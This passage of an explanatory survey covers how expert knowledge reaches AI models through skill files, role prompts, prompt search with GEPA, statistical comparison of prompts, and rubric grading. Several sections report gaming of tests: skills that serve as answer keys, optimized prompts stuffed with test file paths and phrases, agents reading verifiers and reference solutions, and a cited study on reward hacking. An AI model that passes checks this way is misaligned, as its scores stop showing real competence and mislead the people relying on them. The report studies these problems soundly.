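| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

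The researchers' explanation is that pre-training data contains plenty of software and mathematics but much less of the specialized procedures that scientists use. This is plausible, but each domain has so few tasks that one or two unusual ones could change its rank.

One of the largest gains came on a task where agents had to use US river records to find places at risk of flooding. Without skills, they made up thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution, Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the exact function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models had very probably been trained on text about this distribution, just as the pharmacist's model had been trained on the warning about simvastatin, but they didn't use it until the skill named it.

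Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of 54 runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance. The researchers read the runs and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, replaced an approach that already worked, or led the agent to use a tool it couldn't debug. These skills typically contained one correct procedure but no guidance on when not to use it or what to try if it failed.

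Tasks seemed to gain more from shorter skills, and from fewer of them. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the longest skills gained 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills. Nobody shortened a long skill and reran the same task, so the effect of length remains uncertain.

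The average gain may be inflated, because contributors were supposed to submit only tasks that skills made much easier, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Selecting tasks this way is sensible for a test meant to distinguish good skills from bad ones, but it excludes many cases where skills are useless. The benchmark's skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on the scale where skills in general averaged 6.2. So 16.6 points is roughly what a good skill adds to a task that suits it, and a skill downloaded at random would probably add less.

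It is also unclear how much of the gain came from expertise. Some of the most successful skills specified the exact file format that the tests checked, which helps an agent pass without making it better at hydrology. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

### When agents write their own skills

Li, Liu and colleagues used three of the set-ups to test whether a model can write the skill itself, since it may already have much of the relevant knowledge in its weights. One agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

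| Set-up | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none. To find out why, the researchers read a few runs they had picked for their extreme results.

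In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their contents can't have made any difference. In Claude Code, writing the skills took time and effort away from the task. On one task that involved exporting a 3D model, the first agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

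Other skills were confidently wrong. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The agent's skill stated that the scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units accordingly. The second agent ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill for this task specifically warned against assuming millimetres. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this failure was partly the test's fault.)

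The clearest success was also weak evidence. The task was to fix a web page, and the agent's skill listed the faulty components and every item the tests would check, so it was an answer key for that one page.

These results show that a team can't simply ask an agent to write itself a skill and expect better work. They don't show that models are bad at writing down what they know, since many of the skills went unread. The size of the loss also seems to depend on the details of the experiment, because the loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite. The results also don't apply to programs that keep improving a skill by testing it on cases.

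### A sentence or a specification

An experiment at Meta tested how much detail an expert needs to give. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an AI agent design benchmarks for other AI research agents. A benchmark is more useful if it is hard for current models, so lower scores were better. The agent could have cheated by setting impossible tasks, so its own reference solution had to pass, and a language model checked each version for correctness, feasibility and other qualities.

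The agent, Meta's model Muse Spark, designed benchmarks under three conditions. In the first, it had no human direction and chose its own subject. In the second, a researcher gave it a one-sentence statement of what to test. In the third, a researcher wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. One of the benchmarks tested whether a model could judge if a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. Muse Spark also had to attempt the benchmarks, and it scored 90 with no direction, 84.4 with one sentence and 43.5 with the detailed specification. Nemotron, an Nvidia model that the agent was not designing against, scored 80, 81 and 39.1.

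A second benchmark tested whether models could avoid research ideas that had already failed. Across both benchmarks and three models, detailed direction lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points compared with no direction, while a single sentence lowered them by at most 13.8 points and once raised them slightly. The single sentence's advantage over detailed direction was smaller for a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the second benchmark when the agent had one sentence and 84.4 when it had the full specification.

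This is a large effect from very few runs. A single undirected run served as the comparison for both benchmarks, each benchmark had only ten tasks, and each model attempted a task once per version. The detailed specification also came with a curated set of sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources.

Another test kept the sources the same. The agent was building a benchmark about bugs that quietly make a model's training worse, and after five versions Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and told the agent in one branch to set a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 in that branch and 88.1 in the other. This is one split run, but it suggests that concrete advice can help even when the agent already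 has the right material.

Li, Jin and colleagues expect agents to need less direction as they improve. For now, their one-sentence condition looks much like the pharmacist's first draft, because it gave the agent a goal without explaining any of what made the goal difficult.

### Telling a model to act as an expert

A popular shortcut is to begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are an experienced pharmacist". Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that a role can change how a model frames an answer, and even what it answers, but can't give it expertise it doesn't have. They consider it more responsible to supply knowledge for the model to organize and explain than to ask the model to generate that knowledge. Someone who lacks the knowledge can still supply it, for example by having the system retrieve good sources.

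Controlled experiments mostly support them on roles. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematician. The paper also cites two studies from 2025 in which role-playing made reasoning worse or a change of prompt style lowered accuracy.

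Roles did help with format, tone and refusing harmful requests. In one set of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, casting it as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The models tested were small and fairly old, so newer ones may lose less accuracy when given a role.

In medicine, the effect of assigning a role depends on the patients. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence, such as "You are an emergency department physician", to the prompts of five medical models and changed nothing else. The models had to decide whether a patient should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or go to an emergency department. Emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points for 1,466 hospital patients with suspected strokes, but lowered it by about 10 points for 201 cases that were more routine.

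A sentence that short could not have taught the models much about strokes. The role may have made them more likely to call something an emergency, which is often right when a stroke is suspected but often wrong for everyday complaints. If so, a team that tested the role only on urgent cases would wrongly conclude that it had improved the model's medical judgment.

An overall score can also hide changes like this. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. Another language model scored the answers out of five. When a program picked the most suitable role for each question, the average score barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. But the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The roles did best on requests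 for advice, particularly in medicine and psychology, and worst on requests to explain a concept.

None of these studies compared a role with written expertise on the same tasks, so the contrast with *SkillsBench* is indirect. Still, the pharmacist should probably spend her time on the simvastatin rule. If she adds a role, she should use it to set the tone, and check whether the answers are better or only sound more like a pharmacist's.

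### How professionals write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, is the best-known early study of people writing prompts. According to *DimSteer* (2026), it found that people who were not AI experts relied on brittle strategies and folk theories about how models behave. Models have since become much better at following ordinary instructions, so some of those difficulties have probably faded. *DimSteer* also describes a problem that is less likely to go away. People find it hard to anticipate what a model could produce and to turn a loosely defined goal into instructions, a difficulty other researchers call the "gulf of envisioning".

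Much of the newer research is about software developers, who are used to writing precise instructions for machines. For example, *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) surveyed software professionals about how they write, reuse and manage prompts. Doctors and lawyers have received less attention, although Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* reports that analysts and specialists in various fields are already writing skills for their own work.

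Some tools are designed so that these specialists don't have to learn how to write prompts. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) presents a system that interviews the user for 27 to 55 minutes and builds a prompt from the answers. It is meant partly for clinicians, lawyers and teachers, who know what a good output looks like but don't know the vocabulary of prompting. According to the paper, the interview would probably waste the time of experts who already have a mental checklist. The paper does not settle whether users would get better at writing prompts on their own.

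A model can also expand a short request into a full prompt. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) compared prompts that set out a task in full under eight headings with prompts that an AI system had expanded from one sentence. The outputs matched the user's goal about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. In Meta's experiment, by contrast, one sentence was of little use. The results probably differ because a model can fill in the usual details of a familiar task but can't infer the choices that make a new benchmark good, or which mistakes a pharmacist has seen patients make.

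The expert's main contribution is therefore the content, and she doesn't have to write it from scratch. Agent Skills' *Best practices*, a guide to the open standard, warns that a model without specialist material tends to write empty advice such as "handle errors appropriately". It recommends doing a real task with the agent, correcting it along the way, and then turning the corrections and the steps that worked into a skill. The pharmacist would mostly react to drafts, and the maths-tutoring experiment gives some reason to think that a model can write a useful guide based on what experts do. *SkillsBench* didn't test this approach, because its agents wrote their skills without an expert's corrections.

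## Testing and improving prompts, and deciding when to train instead

The pharmacist can't tell whether her longer clarithromycin instruction improves the model's answers just by reading it. A new sentence may fix the reply she had in mind but spoil others, for example by making the model ask about cholesterol tablets when a patient only wants a cough sweet. The team has to run the old and new prompts and compare the results.

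### Comparing two prompts

A fair comparison goes like this:

1. Choose the cases, and decide what counts as a right answer, before running anything. Keep some cases held out.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same cases, with the same model and settings.
3. Repeat the runs, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently.
4. Read the answers that changed, starting with those that got worse.
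5. Run the chosen prompt once on the held-out cases.

Without repeat runs, a team can blame the wording for what is only chance. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. It compared how often each judge changed its verdict with how often the judge contradicted itself on an identical prompt. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four kinds of task. (Repeat runs don't count as extra cases, though. Running 200 cases five times gives a steadier score for each of the 200, not 1,000 cases.)

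If the new prompt differs from the old one in several ways, the comparison won't show which change helped. *clickBrick prompt engineering*, a method from psychiatry, splits an expert's prompt into parts (such as a role, a definition of the symptom and labelled examples) and tests the combinations.

Suppose the pharmacist's team has 200 cases. The old prompt gets 150 right and the new one gets 162.

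| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old prompt right** | 140 | 10 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 22 | 28 |

The prompts did equally well on 168 cases, so only the other 32 provide evidence about which is better. The new prompt fixed 22 of those and broke 10. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 32 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10, in either direction, would happen about 5% of the time (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.05). The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point to about 11 points.

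So a gain of 12 cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence would be much stronger if the new prompt had fixed 12 cases and broken none (p ≈ 0.0005), and even weaker if it had fixed 40 and broken 28 (p ≈ 0.18). Reporting only the two totals hides this difference.

The pharmacist should also read the ten broken cases. If the model now recommends clarithromycin for someone taking simvastatin in even one of them, she should reject the new prompt or repair it, whatever the totals are.

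The evidence gets weaker again if the team tried several prompts and kept the best. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for how much the winner will seem to gain when none of the prompts is really any better:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of prompts tried, and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in score. In the pharmacist's example, σ is about 0.40. For ten useless rewrites tested on her 200 cases, the formula gives an apparent gain of 6 points, or 12 cases, which is as large as the gain she saw. The formula overestimates the gain when k is small. A more exact calculation gives about 4 points, which is still most of her gain, so she needs held-out cases.

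A team with too few cases to set many aside can divide them into groups, pick the best prompt on one group, and use that prompt to analyse the rest, as in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*.

### How much harmless rewording matters

When two prompts perform differently, some of the difference may come from their wording rather than the knowledge in them. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which clinical models' performance varied by 8 to 50% with phrasing and equivalent prompts produced swings of up to 45%.

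The best current models are much less sensitive to wording. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) made 115,200 calls to AI models, with each patient's complaint worded in six ways. Diagnostic accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points across the wordings for all five frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, stayed between 97.5% and 98.2%. These models got over 90% of cases right with every wording, so harder cases might show more variation. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave nearly the same answers to four equivalent clinical prompts, while weaker open models often changed theirs.

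Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording a question changed between 8 and 23% of the answers but made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, because roughly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These changes can still matter to individual patients.

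The kind of rewording matters too. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested questions about medical images, substituting a synonym had the least effect. Switching between asking whether something was present and whether it was absent, while keeping the question's meaning the same, flipped 25 to 35% of answers. The pharmacist's test cases should therefore include patients who ask "Is it safe to take these together?" and others who ask "Is there any reason not to?"

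Models seem less consistent on legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models whether 138 scenarios were covered by a text, phrasing each question in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict every time. A single dissenting answer made a combination count as inconsistent, so this doesn't mean the models were guessing, but a lawyer who asked only once would not know whether she had received the majority verdict.

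Layout seems to matter less than content. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's advice varied about as much with a single paragraph as with bullet points, but varied more when the description of the patient was short. Ghosh (2026) found in *Less Back-and-Forth* that prompts rewritten with a simple checklist scored 7.50 out of 8, compared with 5.67 for the originals. One original was "Plan a vacation in Europe", and the checklist version added details such as the budget and travel style. The gain probably came from adding missing information rather than from neater wording, though this was a small study of four everyday tasks, and the people running the prompts also scored the answers.

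### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

Testing one rewrite at a time is slow, so researchers have built programs that write and test prompts themselves. One of the best known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the prompt. For the pharmacist, it would work like this:

1. The team supplies a simple prompt, a set of judged cases and a way of scoring answers. GEPA splits the cases into a group to learn from and a group for comparing prompts.
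2. GEPA runs a prompt on a few of the learning cases and records the model's reasoning, its answers and their scores.
3. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. It might add, "Ask what other medicines the patient takes before naming an antibiotic."
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few cases. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards it. Otherwise it scores the prompt on the whole comparison group and adds it to a pool.
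5. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of runs. It returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison group.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can use human graders' written explanations as well as their scores, so the one-sentence reasons the pharmacist gave with her verdicts could go straight into the third step.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA chooses which prompt to work on next. It keeps prompts that do best on at least one comparison case and drops any that another prompt beats overall. The more cases a prompt leads on, the more often GEPA picks it. One prompt might handle cholesterol drugs well while another is better on allergies, and working only on the first could lose the allergy rule for good. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by about 12 points, compared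 with about 6 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
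| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (keeping private details private) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| **Average** | **45.23** | **48.91** | **54.85** |

GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task, and GEPA used 3,936 on average. GEPA probably needed fewer because a written record of a failure contains much more information than a single score. But the comparison used only one small model, and GEPA's own developers ran it. They also note that projects using GRPO often use up to hundreds of thousands of runs. GRPO was already ahead on AIME, and it might have caught up overall with more runs.

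### What later tests of prompt search found

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA independently on two newer open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared its prompts with a one-line starting prompt, a prompt written by hand, and a skill file produced by another program, SkillOpt.

On 250 held-out maths problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. It corrected 22 of Qwen's wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong (p = 0.0002). The pharmacist's example had the same number of fixes but far more breakages. The hand-written prompt raised accuracy by 2 points for DeepSeek and 4 for Qwen.

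On HotpotQA, no other prompt clearly beat the one-line prompt. GEPA's prompt made no clear difference for DeepSeek, and for Qwen, GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged. The hand-written prompt lowered scores by more than 2 points on both models. A difference in setup helps explain why GEPA gained 20 points in 2025 but not here. The 2025 system had to search for its documents, whereas these models received them with the question and already scored about 82%.

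SkillOpt showed that a program's own scores can be misleading. Its skill for Qwen raised the HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the cases used for selection, but lowered it by 3.2 points on the held-out cases. With DeepSeek, an edit that told the model to include more qualifying phrases in its answers raised the score by 0.8 points during selection but lowered it by 6.2 on the held-out cases.

A prompt can raise a model's score without making the model better at the task. Much of DeepSeek's gain in maths came from instructions to give only the final answer, in the form the scoring program required. Such instructions are still useful if another program will read the answer.

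GEPA can fill prompts with details of the training cases. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), one prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and listed particular tasks by name, with exact file paths and phrases that the tests looked for. In *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), GEPA's prompt for removing private details from text was 6,074 characters long and contained exceptions that didn't carry over to new cases. A 742-character prompt from a simpler method stated one general rule and scored higher. GEPA did better on some other tasks, and the two methods had the same average accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini.

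Evidence is mixed on whether a prompt developed for one model works well on another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts worked best on the model they were developed for, and that hand-written prompts sometimes beat them on other models. A team that changes models should rerun its tests.

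### Machine-written prompts in medicine and law

In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for spotting errors in clinical notes. Each note contained either no error or one that annotators had inserted. When there was an error, GEPA received the wrong sentence and its correction as it searched for a better prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on the test notes rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

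The result was less impressive on the part of the test that used real hospital notes, where GPT-5 improved from 57.6% to 72.9% but both doctors scored above 75%. The starting prompt was the benchmark's standard one, and the experiment didn't test a prompt that doctors had tried to improve. The experiment therefore shows that the search helped a great deal, but not that it produces better prompts than a doctor would.

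*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison, using Swiss law exams. The human-written prompt described how a law student should approach an exam question. A search method similar to GEPA then rewrote it for four models, using scores and criticism from an LLM judge. On 2,541 new questions, the machine-written prompts scored 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 higher than the human-written one.

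Tuning a prompt on one judge's scores may only fit it to that judge's preferences, so the researchers also had a second judge score the answers. The gains held under the second judge, especially when the prompt had been tuned with the more lenient judge. The lenient judge's feedback led to general advice, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure, while the stricter judge's feedback led to narrow rules that seemed to come from particular training questions. However, both judges were language models, and the researchers read only the ten answers that had improved most, all of which were longer than before.

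An expert should read a machine-written prompt before anyone uses it. For example, one of the narrow rules tells the model not to stray from "defamation under Art. 303 StGB", but Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code covers false accusation, and defamation is covered by Articles 173 and 174. A Swiss lawyer would probably have noticed the error, but the search kept the rule because the prompt as a whole raised the score by 6 points.

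Automatic prompt search may add little when the task is narrow and someone has already written a good prompt. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) found this with a system that asks patients questions before suggesting a medicine. But the company's live service covered ten times as many conditions and had to follow complicated business rules. There, writing the prompt by hand became unmanageable and automatic search was essential.

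### Skill files that a program improves

The same idea works for skill files. When agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their own skills without testing them, they did worse than with no skills. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent test and revise its skills. The agent starts with a skill that contains no specialist knowledge, watches another agent use it, and reads the failures. It then writes one or two new versions, tests them, and sends them to a separate reviewer. It can try up to four versions of each skill. It also uses this process to improve the written instructions it follows when revising skills.

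On 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, agents using GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of trials with the optimized skills, 56.4% with the human-curated skills and 45.5% with no skills. They passed 42.9% with skills that agents had written without testing them.

The human-written skills still scored higher in the more specialized fields of cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). The optimized skills scored higher in software, media and especially mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%). There were only five maths tasks, and without them the optimized skills' overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about one.

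The search also depended on human knowledge, because every task came with a verifier, a program that checks the work. The agent could read the verifiers and reference solutions for its training tasks. On a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, it failed until it read the reference program that had produced the correct files and found the rule for assigning each piece to a part. The people who wrote that program had supplied the missing knowledge. The agent added the rule to the skill, which then passed all five test trials. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only fields where a program can score the work reliably. No such program exists for the pharmacist's replies, so someone would first have to turn her standards into a test.

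### Choosing between a prompt and training

Access to a model's weights may determine whether to prompt or train. Companies keep the weights of most of the strongest models private, so their customers can only write prompts or use any training service the companies offer.

A team that can either prompt or train a model should usually start with a prompt, which takes little effort to set up and, like the pharmacist's rule, is easy to read and correct. A trained model has no line of text that a developer can delete to remove a single rule. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also removes everything else the model learned in that round of training. Myles and colleagues note that a hospital can also store a prompt for audits and have clinicians review it before use, although knowing what instructions a model received doesn't mean knowing why it gave a particular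 answer.

Long prompts have a drawback, because the model has to process the whole prompt every time. GEPA's maths prompt for Qwen increased the input from about 163 tokens per problem to 1,414. For a service with 100,000 conversations a day, that would add about 125 million tokens daily, though providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the added expense. Training costs more at the start and needs more judged examples, but the model can then work without many of the instructions. Training makes more sense for a busy service whose rules rarely change.

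Reliability is the best reason to train. A model may overlook a rule in a long prompt, and instructions don't change some habits at all. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make a small model approve of users' actions only about as often as people do. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no prompt better than the original. This may have been partly due to how GEPA searches. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA can miss solutions that reinforcement learning finds, because GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

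For now, the pharmacist should keep the simvastatin rule in the prompt. If the model still doesn't ask about other medicines after she tests several clear versions of the rule, more rewriting is unlikely to help, and training is worth trying. Her 200 cases would still be useful for checking the trained model, as long as nobody trains it on them.

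## Writing rubrics and having a model grade with them

Grading 200 replies would take the pharmacist several hours, and she would have to repeat it for every new prompt or trained model. If she writes her standards down as a rubric, a judge model can do most of the grading. It reads a reply and answers yes or no for each criterion, and a short program turns the answers into a score. She still has to write criteria that someone else would apply as she does, and she has to check the judge's answers against her own.

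### Writing the criteria

Every reason she gave for rejecting a reply is a possible criterion. Suppose several of her cases involve patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, who ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. She might first write the criterion "Deals with the warfarin problem safely and explains it well". This combines two checks, so there is no correct answer for a reply that explains the danger well but gives bad advice. It also relies on the judge to know what the problem is.

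For *PRBench*, a test of AI models on legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave the experts who wrote the criteria a set of rules that prevent this. Each criterion must be correct, check one thing, include all the information the judge needs, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. Criteria must not overlap, or a reply would lose points twice for one mistake. Together, they should cover everything a perfect answer contains.

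Following these rules, the pharmacist might write this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 8 |
| Says that taking them together raises the risk of bleeding | 4 |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist about pain relief | 3 |
| Suggests that the patient change the warfarin dose without asking anyone | −5 |

The last criterion is a penalty, so it has to describe the fault. If she wrote "Does not suggest changing the warfarin dose" and kept the minus sign, every safe reply would lose 5 points.

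To make weights more consistent, PRBench's experts chose a level of importance before they chose a number. Essential criteria get 8 to 10 points, those that clearly improve an answer get 4 to 7, and optional extras get 1 to 3. Penalties use the same three levels. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a similar test covering physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, used only four weights but asked for a written justification of every criterion. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of those criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so the pharmacist shouldn't expect to get hers right the first time.

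### Turning the answers into a score

One way to calculate a score between 0 and 1 is to give credit both for doing desirable things and for avoiding undesirable ones:

score = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

The pharmacist's weights add up to 20. Suppose reply A advises against ibuprofen, mentions bleeding, and does not suggest a change of dose, but does not refer the patient to anyone. It earns 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 points, so its score is 17/20 = 0.85.

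OpenAI's HealthBench uses a different rule. It adds the weights of all the criteria a reply meets, counting penalties as negative, and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which is 15 here. Reply A gets 12/15 = 0.80. The table shows the scores of four replies under both rules.

| Reply | Criteria it meets | Normalized score | HealthBench's rule |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Advises against it, names the bleeding risk | 0.85 | 0.80 |
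| B | Refers the patient to a clinician | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | All four, including the bad advice about the dose | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| D | None | 0.25 | 0.00 |

For a single question, the two rules always rank replies in the same order. They can disagree about which model is better when a team averages scores over many questions. A reply that contained nothing except the bad advice about the dose would get 0 on the normalized score but −0.33 under HealthBench's rule, and would drag down the average for other questions. (HealthBench sets a model's final average to zero if it comes out negative.)

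Scores under HealthBench's rule also depend on how criteria are worded. If the pharmacist replaced her penalty with "Does not suggest changing the warfarin dose", worth 5 points, reply A would also get 17/20 under HealthBench's rule, even though neither the reply nor her standards had changed. The normalized score is the same with either wording. Akyürek and colleagues use HealthBench's rule for overall results. They use the normalized score to compare types of criteria because, for some questions, all the criteria of one type are penalties.

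Before relying on the rubric, the pharmacist should try it on real replies she has already judged. Here, the trial would reveal two problems.

The first is that reply C beats reply B, though she would probably much rather a patient read B. C gives all the right advice but then suggests that the patient adjust a dangerous drug alone, while B only says to ask a clinician. C wins because, in any weighted sum, enough good points can outweigh a dangerous one. Even with a penalty of −10, the maximum in PRBench, C would score 0.60 and B 0.52. The penalty would have to be more than 12 for B to win.

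In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) avoid this by separating hard rules from principles. A reply gets one point for each hard rule it satisfies. The judge also scores it from 0 to 100 on each principle, and the average of these scores, divided by 101, is added to the total. This adds less than one point, so a high score on the principles can't make up for breaking a hard rule. If the pharmacist's only hard rule is not to suggest changing the dose, C comes last. In *ADARUBRIC*, Ding (2026) instead sets a minimum score for each quality. In Ding's example, an AI agent scores 5 out of 5 for searching and for extracting information but only 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average of 3.8 would pass a cut-off of 3.5, but the agent fails because its reasoning score is below the minimum.

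The other problem is that reply D would score 0.25 whether it was "I'm not sure" or "Yes, that's fine", because no criterion covers telling the patient that the combination is safe. If the pharmacist adds a penalty of −10 for that, the normalized score of "Yes, that's fine" falls to 0.17, but "I'm not sure" rises to 0.50 because it now avoids two faults. A reply can therefore get a high normalized score just because the rubric has many penalties, so it makes more sense to compare replies with each other than to read 0.50 as half right.

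### Three large collections of expert rubrics

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, so a question about labour pains and a question about a rash share few criteria.

PRBench has 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write them. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients might really ask, about 30% of which are conversations with several turns. A second expert reviewed and edited each question and its rubric, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the rules. Other experts then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed,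 and approved 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the criteria are sound, but much weaker evidence that they cover everything they should.

ProfBench is much smaller, with 80 tasks, because each took 10 to 20 hours to create. Thirty-eight specialists from eight countries wrote them and were not allowed to use language models. The tasks are work they might give a junior colleague, such as an investment memo on how an international vaccine fund raises money from capital markets. One criterion for that memo is whether it says that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The specialists then graded reports by three models, making 7,347 yes-or-no judgments with a short reason for each.

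In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench and 65.9% on ProfBench, where it did far better in consulting (80.0%) than in physics (49.3%). The best scores on PRBench were 51% in finance and 50% in law, and they were 39% and 37% on the harder half of the questions. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores show only how difficult the tests were for models a year ago.

Separate criteria can also show where a model is weak. On PRBench's criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. A team that saw a low score there could collect more tax cases, which it would not know to do from an overall score.

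Competent professionals can score well below 100% on a rubric. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had a small model grade physicians' replies to 300 HealthBench questions using the physicians' criteria, and the replies averaged only 37%. The model may have made mistakes, but a long list of criteria also favours replies that cover many points, and a physician may have good reasons to leave many of them out.

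### Checking the judge against experts

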